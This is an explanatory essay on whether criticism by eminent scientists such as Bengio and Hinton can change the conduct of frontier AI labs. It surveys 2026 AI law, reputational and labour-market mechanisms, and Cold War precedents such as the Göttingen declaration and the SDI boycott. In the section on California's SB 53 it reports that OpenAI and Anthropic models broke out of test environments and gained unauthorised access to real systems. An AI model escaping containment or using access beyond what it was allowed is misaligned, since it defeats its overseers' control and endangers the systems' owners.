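# Public criticism by eminent scientists as an informal check on AI companies

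## What it means for scientists to sanction an AI company

On 8 October 2026 the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, urging safety-minded researchers to resign from the firms that train the most powerful AI systems. Scientists use such letters to put pressure on organisations they have no authority over. Bengio can damage a company's reputation among its engineers, the graduates it hopes to hire, its customers and the legislators who may one day regulate it, but he cannot fine the company, inspect it or stop it from releasing a product.

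A reputational sanction is the harm an organisation suffers when others come to think less of it, and it has no legal force. Journalists, customers and former employees can all impose one. An eminent scientist also has a standing among peers, earned through major prizes, founding work or heavy citation, that gives a judgement weight beyond the reasons stated for it. A lay reader who cannot assess a technical claim about AI escaping human control may still take note of who is making it. The companies being criticised are frontier labs, the field's term for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others that train the most capable general AI models. Whether pressure from such scientists changes what the labs do where the law requires little of them is a factual question, and the evidence on it is scattered across several disciplines.

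### Four forms

Public criticism is the easiest sanction for scientists to impose. On 23 September 2026, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio told delegates that the leading companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions". By mid-October, he and Geoffrey Hinton had joined some 400 scientists in signing a letter. Nichols (2026) reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that the letter also pressed for AI breaches to be made public. Much of this criticism is addressed to governments as well as companies. A letter that asks governments for a regulator may embarrass the companies, but only as a by-product, and its signatories could persuade governments without affecting the companies' standing.

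A scientist who refuses to cooperate withholds something the company wants. An academic may turn down a research grant, a seat on an advisory board or an invitation to test a model before its release. Researchers sometimes do this together through a pledge of non-participation, a public promise not to work on or take money from a named programme or organisation. Scientists give up more by refusing than by speaking out, since they lose money or access. Refusal hurts the company only if nobody equally good will step in, and it can backfire because when a sceptical outside tester leaves, the company has one fewer sceptic examining its models.

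A call for staff to leave works through the labour market. The company loses if people quit, if applicants go elsewhere, or if it must pay more to fill the same posts. Economists use the term "compensating wage premium" for the extra pay that workers require to take a job they find disagreeable or wrong. The employees who respond to the call make most of the immediate sacrifice, while the critic may give up nothing.

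Experts can grade AI companies against the same criteria and publish the marks, as panels convened by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, have done in its AI Safety Index. A company that can dismiss a general complaint about the industry may find it harder to explain why it scored lower than its closest rival.

### Whistleblowing, staff protest and law

A whistleblower discloses facts that an organisation has hidden. The disclosure matters because of those facts, so a junior clerk with the right document can make it as well as a prize-winning scientist. An eminent critic usually judges facts that are already public. Whistleblowers also need protection from retaliation by their employers. California's 2025 frontier AI statute, SB 53, extends such protections, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, although Winshell (2025) found in *California AI Law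 Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed the group of people who qualify. A university professor who criticises OpenAI from outside has little use for these protections.

The economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to a failing organisation: exit, which means leaving, and voice, which means staying and objecting. Employees can choose either or use one to amplify the other. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, announced the decision in posts on X that reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon's authority came from three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Outside scientists have no job at the company to leave, so they can only use voice, which some use to persuade others to exit.

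Law differs from all of these because it can compel the company to respond. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in late September 2026 (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI could not ignore the subpoena without risking legal consequences, as it could the Security Council speech of the same month.

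Scientific sanction is harder to distinguish from whistleblowing and staff protest when the critic trained the people being addressed. Bengio's letter is headed "To the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work", and Hinton supervised the doctorate of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. For readers with that history, a public attack on their employer is also a reproach from a teacher, and it may move them in ways that the same words from a stranger would not. Former students also talk to their supervisors, so an outside critic's verdict may rest partly on inside knowledge that nobody has formally disclosed, which makes it somewhat like whistleblowing. If a former student resigns a month after the teacher's letter, the resignation is hard to count because it is an act of staff protest and possibly also an effect of the sanction, and only the person who left can say how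 much each contributed.

### The main critics

Bengio, Hinton and Yann LeCun are three of the four scientists who appear most often in this debate. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, one of the highest honours in computer science, for work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. Fortune (2023) notes that the award brought them the nickname "Godfathers of A.I."

Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal, and the journalist Garrison Lovely has described him as the second-most cited living scientist. He co-founded Element AI, a start-up that the software company ServiceNow bought in 2020. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design. Bengio says the governments of Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it in October 2026. LawZero has no shareholders, but it wants to hire the kind of researchers Bengio is asking to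 leave the labs, so it could benefit if they do.

Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. He worked for Google for a decade and left in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

LeCun, a professor at New York University, led AI research at Meta for years before leaving to found his own company. He has repeatedly dismissed warnings that AI might wipe out humanity and criticised frontier labs for spreading them.

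Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the standard textbook on artificial intelligence with Peter Norvig, who later directed research at Google. Russell received the Award for Research Excellence from the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence and has spent his career in universities.

A lab that Bengio and Hinton criticize can point to LeCun, a third laureate on this list, who thinks their central fear is mistaken. Companies and the public therefore cannot rely on prizes to decide which eminent scientist to believe.

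### What the law covered in December 2026

Formal governance means binding rules with an enforcer: statutes, regulators, courts and licences. It fails for a given piece of conduct when no such rule applies or when the enforcer can act only after the damage is done. In December 2026, binding rules covered some conduct by frontier labs but not all of it, so it would be wrong to say simply that AI was unregulated.

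The US Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress and a president opposed to regulation. On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the government demand limits on how fast capabilities grow. It is still a discussion draft and is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. Most of its measures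 would take 18 months to start, even if Congress passed it at once.

The White House has relied on voluntary arrangements instead of legislation. An executive order of June 2026 created a framework for testing models before release, but specified that it should not be read as authorising mandatory licensing (text reproduced in part in Axios, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six companies signed a safety accord. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and a committee of independent directors to oversee the rest (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

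A promise that is only morally binding depends on much the same force as a scientist's criticism, because a company that breaks it risks its reputation and little else has been specified. The comparison is limited, since a president can retaliate in ways a professor cannot. When the White House's AI task force began work in October, it told the labs to report rogue behaviour by their models. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quoted the accompanying warning: "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licensing scheme as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does. Labs may therefore be deferring to Washington on releases even though no statute requires it.

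California, New York and Illinois have enacted binding frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as resting on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's SB 53, the earliest, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But each company writes its own framework, so it chooses much of the standard the state will hold it to. In the findings of the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), lawmakers declared an intent "to create more transparency" and conceded that collective safety would depend in part on the developers. The act also overrides new city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so local governments cannot fill gaps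 in the state law. A year after the act passed, the details of implementation were still undecided, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices to matter well beyond the state.

A gap in SB 53 became apparent within its first year. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack. The law defines catastrophic risk by reference to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing it. OpenAI could still be sued under other laws, and on 15 November, months after the intrusions,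 California Attorney General Bonta sued the company. The suit alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has more force. Companies that sell the most capable general models in the EU must evaluate them, assess and mitigate what the Act calls systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power in August 2026 to fine these companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and a model that a company uses only internally may never reach that point.

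None of these rules limits how fast a company may raise its models' capabilities or how much automated AI research it may run without human direction. None forbids a lab to train a stronger system while its methods of control lag behind, or sets a minimum share of staff and computing power for safety work. Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE draft the first bill to directly address the pace of development and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Bengio's main complaints against the labs, that they have neglected safety research and are hurrying towards recursive self-improvement, concern conduct that these rules don't cover. This is therefore the area in which to look for any effect that reputational sanctions have and law does not.

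### How to tell whether criticism worked

Anyone who credits scientists with changing a company's conduct has to establish whether it did change, whether it would have changed anyway, and whether the change lasted.

Conduct here means what a company does: which models it trains and releases, how it tests them, which contracts it accepts, what it spends and how it treats staff who object. A chief executive's expression of concern does not count, and a signed promise counts only once the company starts to carry it out. The standard has to be demanding because statements are the easiest response for a criticised company to give.

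It can be hard to tell whether a company would have changed its conduct without scientists' criticism, as the autumn of 2026 shows. Six companies signed the White House accord six days after Bengio's critical speech at the Security Council, but other pressures could also explain the signing. The labs had spent the summer disclosing break-outs by their own models, Coxon's resignation had drawn an enormous audience, the president was personally asking for signatures, and Bonta served the subpoena on OpenAI on the day of the signing. Better evidence would come from a case in which only critics were pushing for the change, or from a comparison with a rival that faced the same accidents and prosecutors but not the criticism. Internal documents and sworn testimony can also help. A company's public explanation is weaker evidence, because companies would often rather attribute a change to principle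 than to legal pressure.

Whether a change lasts takes longest to establish. A company may give way under public attention and return to its old practice a year later, when a rival has pulled ahead or the critics have moved on. The accord will be an example. Its signatories agreed in December to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a board-level review by 31 January 2027, but Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

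## How public criticism could change a company's decision

A company's managers can ignore a scientist's public condemnation unless someone they depend on pays attention to it, or they care about the scientist's opinion themselves. They depend on staff, recruits, customers, investors, and the lawmakers who could regulate them. Anyone who claims that criticism worked should be able to say which of these groups put pressure on the company, because that tells an investigator where to look for evidence. Pressure from staff should show up in resignation letters and salary offers, and pressure from customers in lost contracts. A chief executive who acted out of shame may leave no evidence outside private correspondence.

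### Why anyone believes the critic

Listeners can consider what a critic has to gain by speaking, as well as the critic's eminence. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) describes a model of political advice that the political scientist Randall Calvert published in 1985. In the model, a leader can learn more from a biased adviser than from a neutral one if the biased adviser recommends something that goes against the bias.

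Condemnation by a researcher with a large stake in AI can be stronger evidence that a company is careless than condemnation by a habitual critic. Suppose, using invented numbers for illustration, that the researcher would condemn a careless company 20 per cent of the time and a careful one 2 per cent of the time. The habitual critic would condemn the careless company 95 per cent of the time and the careful one 80 per cent. A listener who initially thinks the company is as likely to be careful as careless should raise the chance of carelessness to 91 per cent if the researcher condemns it, but only to 54 per cent if the critic does.

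In *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, Cukierman and Tommasi (1998) applied similar reasoning to politicians, who know more about the state of the world than voters do. They identified conditions under which a party gains more support the further its proposal departs from its usual position, as when hawks make peace. Petty, Fleming and colleagues report that psychologists have found the same pattern in how much listeners trust a speaker.

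In the October 2026 letter, Bengio admits that he minimised colleagues' warnings for years so he could keep doing work he loved. A scientist who calls his own life's work dangerous is speaking against his interest, which makes the warning more persuasive. The effect is weaker here because LawZero has an interest in hiring from the labs and Bengio has given such warnings before. By Calvert's logic, his first change of mind was more informative than the 2026 letter, and the same warning would be more persuasive from LeCun than from Bengio or Hinton.

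### Staff and recruits

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman argued that exit (leaving an organization) and voice (complaining to it) affect each other. Lowenstein (2025), in an essay on the book, observes that a request is more urgent when the person making it might leave, even if nobody mentions the possibility. A manager who hears a complaint from an irreplaceable researcher has to consider that the researcher might quit, even without a threat. An eminent outsider can make that departure more likely by persuading the researcher that the work is wrong, or that people in the field would respect a resignation.

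Exit without voice is hard to interpret. In Lowenstein's example, a diner who complains that the hamburger is overcooked tells the restaurant what to fix, while one who never comes back could have left for any reason. Engineers may likewise leave an AI company over a policy, but they also leave for money, for family or to found start-ups, and managers who cannot tell why someone left have little reason to change the policy. People who leave also can no longer object at the next meeting. Loyalty, the last word of Hirschman's title, can keep people at a company long enough to speak up.

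Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that key staff still at the company publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Anthropic's managers could do nothing to win Coxon back, but they still needed the staff who agreed.

Public criticism can influence a company through its staff only if they are scarce, trust the critic and have acceptable jobs to move to. Staff opinion can also benefit a company. Frank and Pettit (2018) argue in *Corporations in the Economy of Esteem* that people will accept lower pay from an employer they consider responsible.

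### Customers and investors

David Baron, an economist at Stanford, uses the term "private politics" for campaigns that press a company to change without going through lawmakers or law enforcement. In his 2001 paper *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy*, the activist's influence comes from the possibility of public support. A Nobel Prize-winning scientist with no public following therefore has little influence over a company's sales.

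*Going Head to Head* (Baron, 2003) recounts how Greenpeace stopped Shell from sinking the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage facility, at sea in 1995. Activists occupied it for three weeks in front of television cameras. Sales at German Shell stations fell by 20 to 30 per cent in June, and Shell abandoned the plan that month. Motorists understood the complaint at once and could fill up elsewhere at no extra cost. When the chairman of Shell Germany cited studies that found deep-sea disposal best for the environment, a Greenpeace campaigner replied that ordinary drivers would not follow the technical details. That exchange should worry scientists, since it suggests that a boycott favours the simpler message whether or not it is better supported, and the case against recursive self-improvement is much harder to simplify than the case against sinking the Brent Spar.

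A person who pays monthly for a chatbot can easily switch to another, but a business that has built its software around one lab's models cannot. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst lists ways a safety failure could hurt investors, including legal liability, slower deployments and a loss of trust among business customers. These harms follow from an accident, so a critic who speaks before one happens has to persuade customers that one is likely.

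Baron suspects that most boycotts fail, but he warns against judging private politics by counting them. The number of vetoes understates a president's power because Congress rewrites bills to avoid them, and companies similarly change their policies to avoid becoming targets. Evidence of this influence is harder to gather because a company that gives way in advance never faces a campaign that researchers could study.

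When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it listed the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks to investors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The risk section ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so the entry is weak evidence that this risk changes how Anthropic's managers behave.

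Shareholders also have little power to force a change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share. In Hirschman's terms, outside shareholders can exit but have hardly any voice. If many of them sell, the share price falls, and so does the value of any stock employees hold, which puts pressure on staff again. But Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's reckoning, and a company with that much money can tolerate unhappy investors for some time.

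### Lawmakers

Nichols reported a letter from 400 scientists. It gives a company reason to make voluntary changes if the letter makes a law more likely and those changes would make one less likely.

Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* models the conflict between activists and a company as a game that unfolds over time. Without a regulator, activists keep up a costly boycott in the hope that the company will regulate itself. If there is a regulator, the company regulates itself to pre-empt the law, while activists start and continue boycotts to make the law more likely. Critics of an AI lab may therefore keep criticizing it after it makes a voluntary concession, because they want a law.

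The threat of law has to be believable. A federal bill that has little chance of passing gives a lab little reason to make concessions, while California and the European Union have shown that they will legislate. The threat also fails if the company would welcome the law. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how, within a week of Coxon's post, chief executives of frontier labs called for a slowdown. Public alarm may have moved them, but an executive who fears being overtaken may sincerely want a rule that binds every lab, and asking for one barely restricts the executive's own lab until the rule exists.

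### Executives who want to be respected

Public criticism can put some pressure on a company directly, without an intermediary. *The Hidden Economy of Esteem* (Brennan and Pettit, 2000) starts from the old observation that people want others to think well of them. Nobody can buy that good opinion, because an observer forms it involuntarily. A lab therefore can't gain a scientist's respect by paying for flattering statements. Disapproval also requires no effort or sacrifice from the observer, which helps to explain why people enforce norms even when no one would bother to organise a punishment.

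Esteem also depends on how a person compares with others. Brennan and Pettit point out that a dog owner who leaves a mess on the pavement attracts more contempt where most owners clean up. An executive whose rivals all behave the same way can expect to be thought average.

Frank and Pettit distinguish esteem from the reputation that economists usually study. A company wants to be known for reliable products because that increases sales, and it can earn that reputation without anyone believing that its managers are good people. Esteem requires observers to see a person do right and to attribute it to good character. Frank and Pettit cite a study of public washrooms in New York in which about 35 per cent of women washed their hands when alone and nearly 80 per cent did when somebody else was there. Outsiders don't see much of what matters at a frontier lab, such as how it uses a model before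 release.

Frank and Pettit quote David Hume, who thought honour a weak check on people acting in groups because each is sure of approval from "his own party". An executive who cuts a safety test, for example, can describe it as loyalty to the company and be admired for it by colleagues. To counter this, Frank and Pettit suggest that business could develop a professional ethos like that of judges and auditors, for whom certain breaches mean disgrace. They also suggest that companies could seat outsiders on the committees that decide, publish the deliberations after a delay, or make public commitments that would be disastrous to break.

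### An illustrative calculation

The labour-market route is the easiest one to put into numbers, and every number in the staffing example below is illustrative. The cost of criticism that reaches a company's key staff is:

cost = N[s·r + (1 − s)·d]

In this example, a company has 500 key staff (N), and 2 per cent of them (s) leave. Replacing each one costs $10 million (r), and each person who stays requires an extra $50,000 in pay (d), which is the compensating wage premium. The company spends $100 million replacing the ten people who leave and $24.5 million on extra pay for the 490 who stay, a total of $124.5 million. Most of that comes from departures, so the total depends heavily on how hard people are to replace. If r were $1 million, the total would be $34.5 million.

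Suppose critics ask the company for a detailed safety report and a month's delay to a major release. The report might cost $2 million in staff time and legal review. The delay could cost much more. Particle News put Anthropic's revenue at an annual rate of roughly $47 billion in early May 2026, or $3.9 billion a month. If the new model would have raised a month's revenue at that level by 10 per cent, the company would forgo about $390 million by delaying it.

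A manager who thinks only of money makes a concession when it saves more than it costs. The report pays for itself if it removes 2 per cent of the $124.5 million. The delay loses money even if it wins back every member of staff. It would break even only if the share of staff leaving rose from 2 per cent to about 7.4 per cent, or from ten people to 37. The formula therefore predicts that criticism will lead labs to make cheap concessions, such as publishing reports and admitting outside testers, well before costly ones, such as postponing a release.

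Cheap concessions can also reduce the pressure for expensive ones. If the report satisfied enough staff to halve the cost of the criticism, the company would have only about $62 million to weigh against the cost of the delay. The calculation leaves out customers, lawmakers and esteem, any of which could add to the total. It also treats departures as independent, but ten people who resign together from one team could halt a project and cost the company far more than $100 million.

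### Criticising one company or all of them

The formula gives a much smaller cost when critics condemn the whole industry. Suppose an engineer earns $1 million a year at one lab and could earn the same at a rival, but only $400,000 outside AI, and would give up $50,000 a year to avoid working for a condemned employer. If critics condemn only the engineer's present lab, it must pay $50,000 more a year or lose the engineer to the rival. If they condemn both labs equally, the engineer could avoid a condemned employer only by leaving AI and losing $600,000 a year, and so stays without a raise. If just one of the 500 key staff feels strongly enough to leave AI and nobody else requires extra pay, the cost falls from $124.5 million to $10 million.

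BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic and later left the industry, accusing both companies. According to The State of AI, a website, Anthropic's reputation for safety had attracted Coxon. While Coxon thought one lab was better than the other, a good reputation could draw a researcher away from a competitor. Once Coxon thought both were at fault, the only move left was to leave the field, which most people with a mortgage will hesitate to do.

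Baron recounts that in 2001 the organisers of StopEsso, a boycott of Exxon Mobil's petrol stations, held every oil company responsible for global warming but argued that Esso was by far the worst. A driver who agreed could go to BP, but an engineer who accepts Bengio's call to leave the frontier labs has no better frontier lab to join. Researchers also disagree about whether leaving helps at all. Non-profits and universities can offer an alternative if they have enough money, and students who have not yet specialised can choose another field much more easily.

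Criticism of the whole industry suits scientists who want legislation, since a legislature needs to hear that the problem is general before it regulates every company. A scientist who wants one lab to change its testing should criticize that lab specifically, because criticizing the industry at the same time weakens the message to the lab.

### The race between companies

The main theoretical objection to this is that the labs are racing, so a company that slows down because of criticism loses ground to one that does not. In CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*, Bengio calls the race "a question of survival" even for companies led by people of goodwill, and concludes that only rules for everyone can solve the problem. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic takes a similar view of its own business and expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement.

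If managers believe this, the staffing costs above are trivial. Investors valued Anthropic at about $965 billion after a funding round earlier in 2026. A 1 per cent chance of losing a company worth that much is an expected loss of $9.65 billion, nearly 80 times the cost in the example. Frank and Pettit foresaw that any company's board will refuse to bind itself to a higher standard than the law requires if it thinks the company's survival depends on doing no more. In a race, a resignation can also help the competitor that hires the person.

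AI companies compete on reputation as well as on the quality of their models. Baron's theory allows for this, because a campaign against one company changes its position relative to its rivals. If recruits and business customers prefer the lab they consider safer, a lab can gain by being cautious, and its rival has to match it or lose them. Frank and Pettit give examples from other industries. The clothing company Patagonia has charged more for environmentally friendly products and remained profitable, although no single buyer could expect to make a difference to the planet. The restaurant chain Chipotle advertises meat from animals raised without hormones or antibiotics, and it knows that reporters can check this claim even though its customers cannot.

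A lab can win this kind of competition by being slightly safer than its nearest rival, even if neither is very safe, and it earns credit only for conduct that outsiders can see. Still, a company's good reputation gives critics a standard to hold it to. BP set goals for cutting its carbon emissions in the late 1990s, and Greenpeace praised it. When BP later sought to drill in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge, campaigners used its green image against it, and in November 2002 the company left the group that was lobbying to open the refuge. BP stayed in the oil business, and a shareholder resolution to phase out oil and gas production had won only 7 per cent of the vote.

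Anthropic appears to have made a similar distinction. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the company accepts outside evaluators inside the company whatever its competitors do, but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. The cost formula predicts this division, although a company that had never been criticized might have made the same one.

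## Scientists against governments: nuclear weapons, missile defence and Soviet dissidents

A government that fears a foreign army has a stronger reason to resist criticism than a manager who fears a rival. During the Cold War, prominent scientists tried to change the conduct of West Germany, the United States and the Soviet Union by criticising them and refusing to work with them. Votes, budgets, polls and opened archives make these campaigns easier to judge than the recent ones against AI companies.

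### The Göttingen declaration

In the mid-1950s the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, and his defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, wanted nuclear weapons for the new army, the Bundeswehr. They doubted that the United States would keep protecting West Germany, and they wanted the same standing as Britain and France. Lorenz (2011), in *Protest der Physiker*, reports that Adenauer told the cabinet in December 1956 that the country urgently needed tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. Secret talks with France and Italy about nuclear arms had begun that autumn.

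German physicists had already tried a general appeal. In July 1955 Otto Hahn, the co-discoverer of nuclear fission, persuaded the Nobel laureates at a meeting on Lake Constance to sign a declaration asking all nations to renounce force. More than fifty laureates eventually signed this Mainau declaration, but no government changed anything because of it. The physicists then tried a private approach. *Otto Hahn and the Declarations of Mainau and Göttingen* (Horst Kant, 2002) describes a letter that fourteen of them, most of them members of the government's atomic commission, sent to Strauss in November 1956, threatening to go public if he went ahead. Strauss met some of them in January and raised his voice. He didn't persuade them, but the meeting gave them too little to protest about.

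On 5 April 1957 Adenauer told a press conference that tactical nuclear weapons were "nothing more than a further development of artillery". A week later 18 scientists, including the Nobel laureates Hahn, Max Born, Werner Heisenberg and Max von Laue, published a reply. They released it on a Friday, and Kant thinks Hahn chose the day so that newspapers would cover it over the weekend before the government could respond.

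The text, given in English in the University of Göttingen's *The Manifesto*, explained that one tactical weapon had about the same effect as the Hiroshima bomb and that no known technique could protect a large population from hydrogen bombs. It demanded that West Germany voluntarily give up nuclear weapons of every kind. It added that none of the signatories would help to make, test or use them, though all wanted to continue with peaceful nuclear energy.

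That last wish gave the physicists a personal stake. The Allies had restricted German nuclear research until 1955, and Kant notes that the physicists thought a clear commitment to peaceful work would help them resume it. Heisenberg was indignant about Adenauer's artillery remark, but he had himself called the nuclear industry simply a further development of the chemical industry. *Protest of the physicists*, the English summary of Lorenz's book, concludes that moral responsibility was only one of many motives, and that all the signatories gained in reputation.

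The government first attacked the eighteen professors. Strauss accused them of helping communism. According to The Spectator's *Adenauer and the Gottingen Veto* (1957), Adenauer told party colleagues that the professors were meddling in things they did not understand, and he regretted that they had not come to him first, because he could have steered them towards a harmless appeal to the world powers. But even conservative newspapers praised the professors, and West Germany had an election due in September.

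Adenauer changed tactics within days and invited five of the physicists to the chancellery. He spoke for 45 minutes, two generals explained the military balance, and Hahn sat beside him at lunch. The government's spokesman then produced a draft joint statement that was already prepared. The physicists changed parts of it, but the version they signed left out their central claim, that West Germany would be safest without nuclear weapons, and presented their protest as directed at every country. This gave Adenauer the harmless appeal he had wanted. In exchange, the spokesman announced that the Bundeswehr would receive no nuclear weapons for 18 to 24 months, though Lorenz points out that no decision was due in that period anyway. Kant, however, thinks the scientists more or less held their ground.

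Adenauer's party, the Christian Democrats, also recruited its own physicist, Pascual Jordan, who had helped Born and Heisenberg develop quantum mechanics. Jordan wrote a pamphlet with a print run of 100,000. He argued that physicists were on average less qualified to judge defence policy than a citizen who read the newspaper. The party gave him a promising place on its list of candidates, and he sat in parliament for four years without making a speech. By Calvert's reasoning about biased advisers, Jordan's praise for the government should have persuaded nobody, because he owed it his seat. But it let the Christian Democrats say that physicists disagreed.

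Public opinion moved further than policy. In April 1957, 64 per cent of West Germans opposed nuclear arms for the Bundeswehr, up from 49 per cent a year before the declaration. The share who believed in effective protection against such weapons was 5 per cent, down from 20 per cent in 1955. Lorenz warns that nobody can establish how much of this the declaration caused. Adenauer's own remark had alarmed people, and later that month Albert Schweitzer, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize, broadcast an appeal that Adenauer thought voters accepted without question. Adenauer took enough notice to propose that the cabinet go along with the opposition on nuclear launchers until the election, and he began to talk about "small" and "large" weapons instead of "tactical" and "strategic" ones.

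He then won an absolute majority. In March 1958 the new parliament voted to equip the army with the most modern weapons, wording that allowed for nuclear ones. By 1963 the Bundeswehr had launchers for short-range nuclear missiles, whose warheads remained under joint control with the Americans. West Germany gave up the option of its own bomb only in the 1970s, when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Lorenz attributes that to its allies, who never wanted it to have one. Charles de Gaulle, for instance, called off the talks with France and Italy in 1958. On this account the physicists influenced what the government did for a few months at most.

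Their refusal to work on a bomb had little to do with the result. Adenauer's government could get nuclear-capable weapons from the United States without any German physicists, so it did not yet need the work the eighteen were refusing to do. The refusal might have mattered much more if the talks with France and Italy had produced a joint bomb project.

### The pledge against Star Wars

In the spring of 1985, US officials began recruiting academic scientists for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile defence research programme that President Ronald Reagan launched in 1983 and critics called Star Wars. The officials received about 3,000 inquiries and advertised the academic response as overwhelming.

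Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois responded with a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They wrote, in a text reproduced by the American Physical Society, that anyone who took part would "lend their institution's name to a program of dubious scientific validity". They added that SDI was seeking the involvement of prestigious institutions to win support in Congress. The pledge was therefore an attempt to deny the programme prestige as well as labour.

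The campaign did best at famous departments. At Princeton, 42 of the 56 faculty and senior researchers in physics signed (75 per cent), as did 25 of the 42 in mathematics (60 per cent), according to The Press' *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’* (1985). Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate in the physics department, said one aim was to tell the public that scientists did not think SDI would work. The organisers expected some signatories to be worse off for signing, because military money was growing while other research funds were getting tight.

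Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reported that by 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students in the United States had signed the pledge to boycott SDI research, including majorities in 59 physics departments. In the British departments where a version of the pledge circulated, 545 of 1,051 scientists signed it. Britain had by then received £25.7 million in SDI contracts, and Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research* noted that £8 million of this went to government laboratories, which a university boycott could not affect.

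SDI officials in Washington gave much the same answer. Simon Worden, an assistant to the programme's director, said that only a small percentage of people in the technical and engineering communities had signed, and that very little SDI work was basic research. The numbers favoured the officials on this point, because a funding office needs enough competent applicants to spend its budget, and it can find them among 3,000 inquiries even if 3,700 professors refuse.

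Officials could also punish refusal. Donald Hicks, an undersecretary of defence, told a Senate committee in July 1985 that he was not keen to fund people who openly rejected the department's aims, even for basic research. Physics Today's *APS groups discuss SDI impact on physics* reported that SDI and the Pentagon were paying for a growing share of physics while the signatures accumulated.

About 90 scientists and engineers put their names to a rival group that supported SDI. They included the physicists John Wheeler and Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The group told the Senate that thousands of others agreed with it. Ninety is far fewer than 6,500, but neither figure can show what the profession thought, because both include only people who chose to sign.

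### What a random sample added

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposed SDI, paid the polling firm Peter D. Hart Research Associates to survey physicists. The firm drew names at random from the American Physical Society's membership directory and interviewed 549 physicists by telephone for about 25 minutes each.

A petition does not show the views of people who did not sign. They may support the programme, oppose it but dislike boycotts, need the money, or never have seen the form. When pollsters choose names at random, every member has the same chance of selection, so a few hundred answers can represent the whole membership. With 549 interviews, chance alone would rarely shift a result by more than about 4 percentage points. People interviewed by telephone also do not have to decide in front of colleagues. Random selection does not correct for loaded questions or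 for people who decline to be interviewed, so the sponsor's opposition to SDI still matters.

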